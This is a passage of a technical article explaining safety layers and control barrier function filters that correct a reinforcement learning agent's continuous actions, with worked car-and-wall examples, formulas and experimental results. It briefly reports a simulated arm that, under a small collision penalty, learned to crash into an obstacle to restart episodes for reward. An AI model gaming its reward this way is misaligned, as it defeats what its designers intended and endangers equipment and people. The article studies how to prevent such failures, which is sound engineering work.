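# Safety layers and control barrier function filters for exploration with continuous actions

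## Why a learning robot's actions are corrected before they are executed

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring higher rewards. When the agent controls a robot arm, a vehicle or the cooling plant of a data centre, some of the actions it tries would break equipment or injure people. A safety filter checks every action before the machine carries it out and changes any that would lead to failure.

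Work on continuous actions, which are real-valued quantities such as a torque or a steering angle, often uses two kinds of filter. A safety layer is the last layer of the neural network that chooses the action, and it usually uses a model of the danger learned from data. A control barrier function (CBF) filter uses a function of the machine's state that is non-negative in a safe region, and it corrects any action that would make the function's value fall too fast.

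### The learning loop

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, described an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose loop is a convenient model for the rest. At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, which for a robot arm might hold the joint angles and velocities. The policy $\mu$, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state and here a neural network, turns the state into a vector of real numbers. The algorithm adds random exploration noise $\mathcal{N}_t$, because an agent that only repeated its current best guess would have little chance of finding a better one. The machine therefore receives

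$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \mathcal{N}_t ,$$

moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent collects a reward $r_t$. The algorithm stores the record $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ in a memory, the replay buffer. From random samples of that memory a second network, the critic $Q(s,a)$, learns to predict the discounted sum of future rewards after action $a$ in state $s$. Training then shifts the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the critic's prediction.

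Nothing in the learning loop checks whether an action is dangerous. The policy starts as a network with random weights, so its first actions are close to arbitrary, and exploration noise continues to disturb its actions after it has improved. A safety filter takes the proposed action after the algorithm has added the noise and outputs the action the robot executes. A time step at which the two differ is called an intervention. Because the filter acts after the noise is added, it covers exploratory actions as well as the ones the policy considers best. In *The Safety Filter*, a review that puts the many existing designs into one framework, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) say such filters have become useful in learning because they let an ordinary algorithm that does not account for safety explore freely.

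Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that when an agent has a small set of discrete actions, one can train a classifier on old data and remove the actions it marks as unsafe. With continuous actions, there are infinitely many candidates to check. Dividing the range into a grid makes the number finite, but it quickly becomes too large. Lillicrap and colleagues count $3^7 = 2187$ combinations for a seven-joint arm with only three values per joint, and with ten values per joint there are ten million. A filter for continuous actions therefore has to describe the safe actions as a region defined by inequalities and use optimisation to find a point in it.

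### Penalties and budgets

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever damage occurs is simpler than correcting actions, but the robot must cause damage before it can learn to avoid it. The critic lowers its estimate for a harmful action only after the replay buffer contains examples of the harm. Dalal and colleagues note that the agent has to violate the constraint often enough for the effect of the penalty to propagate back to the decisions that led to the violation.

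In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) tested how sensitive learning is to the size of the collision penalty. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target in a plane while avoiding a round obstacle, over 15,000 episodes and with three random seeds, and varied only that penalty. At the lowest penalty (20 points), the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. Its best strategy was to rush at the target for the proximity bonus and, if the obstacle was in the way, to hit it and start a new episode. At the highest penalty (1,000 points), the arm collided less but stayed near its starting pose and ignored the target. It earned comparable rewards with penalties of 100 and 200 points, but had half as many collisions with the larger one. This is one small task in simulation, and Pham and colleagues believe that a good enough reward could eventually reduce collisions efficiently,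 but searching for that reward on a real arm would itself involve collisions.

A more principled version replaces the penalty with a budget. The designer assigns a cost $c(s,a)$ to unsafe behaviour and requires the policy to keep the expected total below a threshold $\xi$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this as one of the most popular formulations:

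$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{\,h}\, c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \xi ,$$

where $h$ counts the steps of a run, $H$ is the last step and $\gamma_c$ discounts later costs. The expectation averages over runs, so a bad run can hide behind many good ones. Suppose a crash costs 1, ends the run, and there is no discounting. A budget of 0.01 then accepts one crash in a hundred runs, which over 15,000 training episodes comes to 150 crashes by an agent that has kept to its budget throughout.

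Filters aim at a stricter condition, which Wachi and colleagues relate to control barrier functions:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi\,\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } h .$$

Here $\xi$ is a limit, such as a maximum temperature, that no run may exceed at any step. Dalal and colleagues add that this condition must hold during learning, not only for the final policy.

A small budget on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the risk of each run, because the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once can never exceed that expected number. It cannot bring the risk to zero unless the budget is zero. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, therefore reject budgets for catastrophic failures, because they permit rare disasters on individual runs. This objection is much weaker when the stakes are smaller.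 Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which should not bump into toddlers or damage valuables, but whose occasional failures may be acceptable if they are rare enough. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise see high potential for penalties and budgets where unsafe actions do no major damage, since these methods need no explicit model of the machine or its surroundings. A filter does need some such knowledge, and most of its difficulties arise from this requirement.

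### A car in front of a wall

Even a condition imposed on every step can take effect too late if it rules out only the damage itself. Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance $d$ to the wall and its speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². To stop from speed $v$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2 \cdot 2) = v^2/4$, which is 1 m at a speed of 2 m/s. If the car is only 0.9 m from the wall at that speed, it will hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s even with full braking, but a collision sensor would detect nothing until the impact.

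An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which nobody can prevent a disaster. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The standard answer is to work with sets of states, and most of the theory can be explained with four terms.

The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states with $d < 0$, where its front would be past the face of the wall. A car at rest with its bumper against the wall counts as safe.

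A *control-invariant set* is a set of states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. The states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall form such a set, because the car can remain stopped. The states with $d \ge v^2/2$, in which the car keeps at least twice its stopping distance, also form one. The set of all states with $d \ge 0$ is not control-invariant, because a car 0.9 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s will leave the set whatever the driver does.

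The *maximal safe set*, written $\Omega^*$, is the largest control-invariant set that contains no failure state. If the car cannot reverse, $\Omega^*$ consists of all states with $d \ge v^2/4$. States outside $\Omega^*$ that are not yet failures look harmless, but the car can no longer avoid failure from them.

The *safe action set* contains the actions that, in a given state, keep the system inside the chosen control-invariant set. Oh and colleagues define it with the maximal one:

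$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^* \,\}.$$

The car's action is an acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s², held for a control step of 0.1 s. At a speed of 2 m/s, the set of safe actions shrinks as the car nears the wall. The right-hand column shows what a filter should do when the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s².

| Distance to the wall | Safe accelerations (m/s²) | Executed action when the policy proposes +1 |
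|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | −2 to +2 | +1 (no intervention) |
| 1.2 m | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 m | −2 to −0.98 | −0.98 |
| 1.0 m | −2 only | −2 |
| 0.9 m | none | no safe action exists |

At 1.2 m from the wall, the car may coast but not accelerate, because coasting for one step brings it 0.2 m closer and leaves just enough room to stop. At 1.1 m, a filter that checked only for a collision within the next step would let the car speed up, since it would still be almost 0.9 m from the wall when the step ended. By then, no correction could stop the car before it hit the wall.

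### The general filter

The right-hand column follows a single rule: execute the safe acceleration that lies closest to the proposed one. Written for any number of action dimensions, the rule is

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

Action projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Closeness is usually measured by squared Euclidean distance, though Krasowski and colleagues state the problem for an arbitrary distance function. If the proposed action is already safe, the distance can be zero, so the filter passes the action unchanged.

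The rule looks only one step ahead, but it protects the machine for as long as the machine runs. If the current state is in the control-invariant set, then by definition at least one available action keeps the system there, so the minimisation has a solution. The filter executes that solution, the next state is also in the set, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Only the set accounts for what happens beyond the next step, which is why so much of the work goes into finding one. The protection can fail if the machine starts outside the set, or if the model's prediction of the next state is wrong by more than the filter allows for.

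Hsu and colleagues call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it uses the maximal safe set and overrides only those actions that would take the system out of it. Deriving such a filter for the car takes one line of algebra, but nobody can compute one for most robots of practical interest, so engineers use a smaller control-invariant set that they can find and check. The filter then forbids some safe actions. With the set $d \ge v^2/2$, for instance, a car at 2 m/s has to keep 2 m from the wall, although 1 m would be enough. Krasowski and colleagues allow a filter with a hard guarantee to reject safe actions, but never to accept unsafe ones. Too much caution makes the robot useless, since a robot that never moves also stays inside a control-invariant set.

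Some filters correct actions without solving the projection problem. In the framework of Hsu and colleagues, a filter has a monitor that judges the proposed action, a scheme for intervening, and a fallback policy, which is a controller whose only task is to keep the system safe. For the car, the fallback policy is full braking, and the monitor checks whether full braking would still stop the car in time after the proposed action. The simplest intervention switches to the fallback policy whenever this check fails. At 1.1 m, such a filter would brake at 2 m/s², whereas the projection brakes at 0.98 m/s². Abrupt switches can make a machine chatter at the edge of the safe set when the learned policy keeps proposing actions that lead out of the set, so designers often choose a smoother correction. With either kind of intervention, the fallback policy only has to remain able to act, and it may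 never do so.

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of keeping a learning agent's actions safe, using five learning algorithms on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Projection makes the smallest correction that renders the proposed action safe, replacement substitutes a safe action unrelated to the proposal, and masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions. All three kept the system safe, but replacement performed best on average, so the smallest correction is not necessarily the best one for learning. The study covered only two stabilisation tasks, but it shows that methods that all keep the system safe can differ in their effect on learning.

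### Origins

Both the safe sets and the method of correcting actions come from control theory. Rufus Isaacs studied games of pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Reachability analysis now uses the same mathematics to compute maximal safe sets, with the controller as the evader and the worst possible disturbance as the pursuer. Wieland and colleagues introduced control barrier functions, and Ames and colleagues refined them. By 2014, Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada had turned them into a quadratic program (QP), which minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints, and applied it to adaptive cruise control, a problem similar to the car and the wall. In reinforcement learning, Pham and colleagues built a QP into the policy network in 2017, using constraints written by engineers. A year later, Dalal and colleagues replaced the handwritten constraints with a model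 learned from logged data. The approach is still being developed. *FAITH* (2026) trains policies through a learned filter for systems with many state variables, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does so for robots that play a touchdown game, including matches on real hardware against a human opponent.

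## Safety layers that learn a linear model of the safety signal

Dalal and colleagues designed their safety layer for systems such as industrial cooling plants, which may have no written equations but usually have operating logs. A small neural network learns from single steps in the logs how strongly each action changes a quantity that has a limit, such as a temperature. A short formula then corrects any action that the network predicts will push the quantity over its limit. The method does not require knowing how the operators chose the logged actions, which is often impossible to reconstruct.

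### The safety signal and its model

A safety signal $c(s)$ is a measurable quantity that must stay at or below a limit $C$ in every state. It can be a temperature, a joint torque or, with the sign reversed, the distance to an obstacle. A machine may have several signals, each with its own limit. Dalal and colleagues do not try to predict the whole next state $s'$. They predict only the next value of each signal:

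$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a .$$

The vector $g(s)$ has one entry for each dimension of the action, equal to the predicted rise in the safety signal per unit of action in that dimension. A neural network computes $g$ from the state, so the entries can vary with the state in complicated ways. For any given state, however, the predicted change in the signal is linear in the action.

The network learns from records $(s, a, s')$ by least squares. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the sum, over all records, of

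$$\Big(c(s') - \big(c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a\big)\Big)^2 .$$

To imitate logs of unknown origin, Dalal and colleagues generated their data by taking purely random actions for 1,000 episodes per task. A network with a single hidden layer of 10 units was enough, and continuing to train it while the agent learned brought no benefit. When they held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the network predicted the safety signal more accurately, but the resulting safety layer worked less well. They concluded that varied data matter more than a low validation error. Prediction error alone is therefore a poor guide to how well the layer will protect the machine.

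### The correction in closed form

Putting the linear model into the projection rule gives a quadratic program:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_a \tfrac12 \lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(s) + g_i(s)^{\top} a \le C_i \ \text{ for every signal } i .$$

Each constraint divides the space of actions along a flat boundary, with the actions that the model considers safe on one side. A constraint is active if its boundary holds the solution back from the proposed action. Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one constraint is active at a time, and then no solver is needed. The shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which here means along $g$. Moving the action by $-\lambda g$ lowers the predicted signal by $\lambda\, g^{\top} g$, and this must equal the amount by which the prediction exceeds the limit. For each signal the layer therefore computes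 a multiplier

$$\lambda_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c_i(s) + g_i(s)^{\top} a_{\text{prop}} - C_i}{g_i(s)^{\top} g_i(s)}\right),$$

picks the signal with the largest multiplier, and executes $a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda_i\, g_i(s)$. If every multiplier is zero, the proposed action passes unchanged.

Suppose the safety signal is 0.8, its limit is 0.9, $g = (0.2, 0.1)$, and the policy proposes the action $(1, 0.5)$. The model predicts that the signal will rise by $0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$ to 1.05, which is 0.15 above the limit. Since $g^{\top}g = 0.05$, the multiplier is $0.15/0.05 = 3$. The layer subtracts $3 \cdot (0.2, 0.1) = (0.6, 0.3)$ from the proposed action and executes $(0.4, 0.2)$, for which the predicted signal is 0.9.

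The proposed action in this example points along $g$, so the correction only shrinks it. Usually the correction also changes the action's direction. For a proposal of $(0.5, 1)$, the multiplier is 2 and the layer executes $(0.1, 0.8)$. The correction subtracts twice as much from the first component as from the second because the first affects the signal twice as strongly.

The computation takes three lines of code. It is also differentiable almost everywhere, which matters when training passes the policy's gradient through the layer. Dalal and colleagues had first tried a network that took both state and action as inputs and could represent any dependence on the action. With this network, they searched for a safe action by gradient descent at every step. This corrected unsafe actions, but it was slow and numerically unstable, and it could stop at a local minimum.

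### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer with DDPG on four simulated tasks. In the two Ball tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a moving target while staying inside an interval (one dimension) or a cube (three dimensions). In the two Spaceship tasks, it controls the thrust of a ship that must reach a fixed target without touching the walls of a corridor or of a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends when the ball leaves its region or the ship's bow touches a wall.

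Dalal and colleagues compared the safety layer with reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent comes within a set margin of the boundary. They tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23, with ten random seeds for each, and used the best margin in each task for the comparison. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

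The safety layer kept the violation count at zero in all four tasks and for all ten seeds. With reward shaping, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every margin, and the best margin differed from task to task with no visible pattern. In the Ball tasks, the agent with the layer also reached the highest return, and did so much sooner. In the Spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target.

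The Spaceship result depends a good deal on the design of the task. The ship earns 1,000 points at the target and nothing anywhere else, and every contact with a wall sends it back to the start. Without the layer, an untrained agent crashes before it finds the target. With the layer, it wanders in a closed space until it reaches the target by accident and gets a reward it can learn from. The layer's advantage could be much smaller in an open space, or where a crash does not end the episode.

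The count of zero violations covers only what came after pretraining, because the random episodes that supplied the data could end at the limit. In a real plant, Dalal and colleagues would set a cautious limit below the dangerous one and let a conservative backup controller take over whenever the signal reached it. Data collection would then cause interruptions instead of damage, provided that the plant already has such a controller.

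### What a one-step linear model leaves out

The formula $c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a$ predicts that the signal will not change if the action is zero. This is correct for the ball, whose velocity is the action, but wrong for anything with momentum, such as the spaceship, which keeps drifting when its engines are off.

The car in front of the wall shows how serious the omission can be. At 2 m/s, the car covers 0.2 m in a control step of 0.1 s, and full braking or full acceleration changes that by only 1 cm. A network trained on random accelerations would learn this 1 cm effect but miss the 0.2 m. If the safety signal is the distance to the wall and the limit is zero, the layer would not correct any action until the bumper was 1 cm from the wall.

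Dalal and colleagues handled inertia by tightening the limit so that corrections start early. They confined the ball to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 within a region from 0 to 1, and kept the ship 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of width 1. A fixed gap works only up to the speed it was chosen for. The car would need a gap of about 1.2 m when coasting at 2 m/s, but only 0.35 m at 1 m/s. An engineer could make the gap depend on speed, but that would require knowledge of the brakes, which the method was meant to avoid needing.

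The closed form can also fail in a corner, where the proposed action violates two constraints at once. If two walls each limit one component of the action to at most 0.2 and the policy proposes $(1, 0.8)$, the multipliers are 0.8 and 0.6. The layer corrects only for the larger one and executes $(0.2, 0.8)$, which still violates the other constraint. A QP solver would return $(0.2, 0.2)$. Corners caused no problems in the four tasks, and Dalal and colleagues suggest merging a few signals into one, such as the distance to the nearest wall. They leave modelling many signals jointly to later work.

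The formula does not account for the limits of real actuators. Suppose a disturbance has pushed the signal in the worked example to 1.2, and each component of the action must lie between −1 and 1. For the proposal $(1, 0.5)$ the formula returns $(-1.2, -0.6)$. Clipping this to the permitted range gives $(-1, -0.6)$ and a predicted signal of 0.94, which is still above the limit of 0.9, although the permitted action $(-1, -1)$ would meet it. At a signal of 1.3, no permitted action is enough. While every signal is within its limit, the program has a solution because the zero action satisfies all the constraints of the linear model. Once a signal has crossed its limit, when correction matters most, the program may have no solution.

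Finally, the method does not bound the error of $g$. Least squares keeps the average error small over the pretraining data, but the agent later visits states that random actions rarely reach. The projection has no safety margin for such errors, since it places a corrected action exactly on the predicted limit. If the first entry of $g$ in the worked example were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the executed action $(0.4, 0.2)$ would take the signal to 0.94.

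### OptLayer and constraints written by hand

The OptLayer of Pham and colleagues, published a few months earlier, avoids several of these problems by relying on engineers to supply the constraints. It solves the full QP, with any number of linear constraints, using an interior-point method that usually converged in about five iterations. For an industrial arm with six joints, it used 36 constraints on joint positions, velocities and torques and 20 to prevent collisions. A program generated the joint constraints from the manufacturer's description of the robot. The collision constraints took more work, including making simplified convex shapes for every link of the arm.

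Each collision constraint limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. If $d$ is the distance between them, then below an influence distance $d_M$ the layer requires

$$\dot d \ \ge\ -\xi\, \frac{d - d_m}{d_M - d_m},$$

where $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes, $d_m$ is the closest permitted approach and $\xi$ sets the permitted speed. The arm must slow down as it comes nearer, and at $d_m$ it may not approach at all. The constraint therefore acts well before contact, which a limit on the distance one step ahead does not do. It suits this arm because each action is a change in the joint angles, so the policy in effect commands velocities.

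In 7,000 simulated episodes, the arm never collided when OptLayer corrected its actions. The corrections added 4 ms to a time step of about 60 ms. Pham and colleagues also trained a real arm from scratch for six hours to reach a fixed target, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm never touched the cake.

Their simulations also showed that keeping an agent safe does not ensure that it learns well. The unfiltered agent needed 5,350 episodes to reach an average reward of 700. A filtered agent that learned from its proposed actions needed 4,950, and one that learned from both the proposed and executed actions, with a reward penalty for unsafe proposals, needed 3,250. An agent that learned from the executed actions alone never reached that reward, though it was as safe as the other filtered agents.

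OptLayer's protection depends on the accuracy of its constraints. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that constraints are hard to write down when the dynamics are uncertain, and that a constraint may take effect only if a camera has located the obstacle correctly. Dalal and colleagues removed the need to write constraints by hand, but gave up the assurance of a known robot geometry.

### Tests on harder tasks

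The first follow-up tests of the learned layer used a cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey with its own experiments, added the layer to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and limited the cart's position. The layer kept the cart within the limit better than a reward penalty did and did not slow learning, but the slack that determines how early it reacts had to be tuned carefully. In *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark for safe control, PPO with the layer eventually violated the constraints about as rarely as two controllers that started from an approximate physical model, but it needed far more training data. PPO with the layer had difficulty balancing tracking against safety on a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a path that ran partly outside the permitted region.

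Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the layer on six tasks with five seeds each in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022). The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation for an agent with no safety method and for the same agent with the layer.

| Task | Final policy, no layer | Final policy, with layer | During training, no layer | During training, with layer |
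|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 62.6 | 8.0 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 12.9 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| Arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.6 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

The layer lowered the final policy's violation rate in every task, though barely for the point robot, and the rate stayed far above zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to errors in the linear approximation and to a correction based only on the next step.

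However, their version of the layer differs from the original in two ways that make its task harder. Its safety signal is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, whereas Dalal and colleagues used a distance. A distance shrinks gradually as the agent nears a wall, but the binary signal stays at 0 until failure, so the network has to predict the whole jump from the state and the action. The network also learned alongside the policy instead of beforehand, and the layer stayed off for the first fifth of training. The table is therefore strong evidence that the layer does not work well without a smooth signal and prior data, but weaker evidence about the layer as Dalal and colleagues described it.

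In *GUARD*, a benchmark with eight simulated robots, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of the linear model by comparing the layer with a method that learns the cost as an unrestricted function of state and action. The linear model did well on a drone with four controls and an arm with three joints. Costs rose sharply on a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose feet strike the ground and whose dynamics are highly nonlinear. The number of motors alone does not explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues found no steady trend across robots of increasing complexity. They report that layers cut costs more than most of the alternatives overall, but layers came last for safety on average over four selected tasks.

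### Repairs for conflicting constraints

When several robots must avoid one another, more than one constraint is nearly always active. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) extended the layer to three simulated agents moving in a plane. They kept the learned linear model, with six constraints, and replaced the closed form with a QP solver. Under normal conditions, the agents had no collisions during training or testing in ten runs of 8,000 episodes each. This is the closest later work has come to repeating the 2018 result of zero violations, and both experiments used smooth signals, pretraining on random actions and simple dynamics.

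Sheebaelhamd and colleagues then made the task harder by disturbing the agents at every step or letting episodes begin in unsafe states. The QP now often had no solution, which affected 56.7% of episodes with disturbances and 20.9% of those with unsafe starts. When there was no solution, the layer could not correct the action.

Their remedy lets the solver exceed each limit by an amount $\epsilon_j$, at a price:

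$$\min_{a,\ \epsilon \ge 0}\ \lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 + \rho \sum_j \epsilon_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(s) + g_j(s)^{\top} a \le C_j + \epsilon_j .$$

This program always has a solution. If the price $\rho$ is larger than every multiplier of the original program, the two give the same action whenever the original can be solved. Otherwise the soft version picks an action that keeps the total excess small. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set $\rho$ to 1,000 by inspection. The number of collisions during training fell steeply:

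| Condition | No layer | Strict limits | Soft limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |

Soft limits did not visibly reduce reward when disturbances were the problem. With unsafe starts, they gave a clearly lower average training reward than having no layer (−136 against −94). Some of the remaining collisions may come from exploration noise rather than the constraints, because the algorithm adds the noise after the projection and the layer never checks it.

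### Looking further ahead than one step

Soft limits help only after the machine reaches an unsafe state. To keep it from getting there, a learned filter must predict more than one step ahead. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future failure after a given action. Like the ordinary critic, it learns by passing information about failures back to the decisions that preceded them, so pretraining must include a varied set of unsafe actions.

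The Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) of Zhang and colleagues combines a critic of this kind with a correction. Its critic $Q_c(s,a)$ predicts the discounted sum of all future costs, and an action counts as safe if this sum is at most $\delta = 0.1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps away still adds 0.37 to the sum, so the critic can rule out an action long before the damage occurs. The method then works in two stages:

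1. Training penalises the policy whenever the predicted cost of its action exceeds $\delta$, so that most proposals are already close to safe.
2. At each time step, the layer shifts the proposed action by up to 20 small gradient steps, each of which lowers $Q_c$, until the prediction falls below $\delta$.

The second stage is close to the gradient search that Dalal and colleagues had abandoned. The first stage makes this search practical by starting it near a good answer. USL is still slower than the linear layer, running at about 400 decisions a second on a desktop computer compared with 1,250.

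USL reduced the final violation rate to 0.6% for the four-legged robot, 0.2% for the quadrotor and the arm, and zero for the cart-pole. For the four-legged robot, most of the reduction came from the penalty. The robot broke the speed limit in 5% of steps with the penalty alone and in 39% with the correction alone. USL also violates the constraints during training, in 5.4% of steps for the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues say they want a safe final policy and do not try to rule out violations during training, which Dalal and colleagues built their layer to do.

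Another multi-step design projects actions using a Lyapunov function, which bounds the future constraint cost. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) reports that this is difficult in practice because each new policy contains a projection that depends on earlier safe policies. Copying the result into a single network removes this dependence, but the copying errors led to frequent constraint violations.

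*Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (2024) also uses a flat boundary between safe and unsafe actions, but its network outputs the boundary directly for each state instead of predicting the safety signal. One version learns from labelled examples, which require a control-invariant set to produce, and the other learns by trial and error. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motors, an agent using the second version earned about the same reward as an unfiltered agent and committed violations about as often as an agent trained with an adaptive penalty.

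Work from 2026 further reduces failures during learning but does not eliminate them. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter to distinguish actions after which the system can still be kept safe from actions after which it cannot. On a cart-pole and a simulated walker with six motors, it had at least a hundred times fewer training failures than established methods. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to the QP, but learns its parameters by reinforcement learning so that it accounts for several future steps. Because the filter keeps the structure of a QP, an engineer can check a sufficient condition for the system to remain safe indefinitely, which was not possible with the 2018 layer. This check does not yet cover uncertainty in the system, and the filter has not yet been tested on real machines.

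### The 2018 result today

Later methods have kept the projection more than the learned linear model. According to *X-Safe* (2026), projection onto a safe set is now the dominant approach for continuous actions among methods that offer guarantees, and the set typically comes from control barrier functions or reachability analysis. The zero violations reported in 2018 were achieved on four simple simulated tasks with smooth signals and generous gaps. Later tests give no reason to expect the same result on a legged robot, or on a system whose only safety signal is the failure itself.

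Many recent layers start from a constraint that someone supplies. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) confines the acceleration of a drone in a narrow maze to an ellipse. At one stage of training, about two thirds of the policy's proposed accelerations lay outside the ellipse, yet every executed acceleration satisfied the constraint to within numerical precision. The layer guarantees only that the acceleration stays within the ellipse, so it protects the drone only to the extent that the ellipse describes the danger correctly. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) presents a layer for large robot policies that also takes its constraints from task knowledge or from statistics of demonstrations. The paper lists learning them from interaction data as future work.

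*VLSA* (2025) comes closest to the original computation. It filters the actions of vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its QP, like the one Dalal and colleagues solved in closed form, has a single linear constraint, but that constraint comes from a control barrier function rather than a learned prediction of the next signal. On tasks with only translational movements, the filter raised the collision-avoidance rate from 18.7% to 77.9%.

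## How a control barrier function filter computes its correction

A control barrier function filter projects the proposed action onto a linear constraint, as a safety layer does, but it derives the constraint from the machine's equations of motion rather than from logged data. An engineer supplies these equations and a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on a control-invariant set. The filter uses them to calculate how fast each action would make $h$ fall, and it lowers the maximum permitted rate as $h$ approaches zero.

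### The definition

The theory covers machines whose state $x$ changes according to

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u ,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state and $u$ is the action. The term $f(x)$, called the drift, describes how the machine moves when the action is zero. The matrix $g(x)$ describes how strongly each component of the action changes the state. Both can depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action enters linearly. For the car in front of the wall, the state is the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, and the action is the acceleration, so $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = u$.

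The chain rule gives the rate at which $h$ changes:

$$\dot h(x,u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u .$$

Here $L_f h$ is the change in $h$ due to the drift, and $L_g h$ has one entry for each component of the action, equal to the change in $h$ per unit of that component. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a control barrier function if in every state some permitted action satisfies

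$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

The function $\alpha$ must be strictly increasing and satisfy $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice is to multiply $h$ by a positive constant, also written $\alpha$, which turns the condition into $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$.

An older version of the method uses a function such as $1/h$, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Engineers now usually prefer $h$ itself because it remains meaningful if a disturbance pushes the machine out of the set.

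### The braking car

A suitable function for the car is the distance that would remain in front of it after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} ,$$

where $a_{\max} = 2$ m/s² is the strongest braking available. Its rate of change is

$$\dot h = -v - \frac{v}{a_{\max}}\,u ,$$

so the drift contributes $-v$. This is the term that the learned linear model left out. Solving the condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ for the acceleration gives an upper limit:

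$$u \ \le\ a_{\max}\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 5 m from the wall and a speed of 2 m/s, $h = 5 - 1 = 4$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the acceleration limit is $2\,(0.5 \cdot 4/2 - 1) = 0$, so the car may coast but not accelerate. With $\alpha = 1$, the limit is 2 m/s², the engine's maximum. At 1 m from the wall, $h$ is zero and the filter requires full braking for any $\alpha$. The table gives the largest acceleration (in m/s²) the filter permits at 2 m/s.

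| Distance to the wall | $h$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 m | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 m | 1 | −1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A small $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene early and forbid many harmless actions, while a large $\alpha$ delays the intervention until just before the last moment.

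### Why the condition keeps the system safe

If $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ holds at every moment, $h$ can fall no faster than a quantity that decays exponentially:

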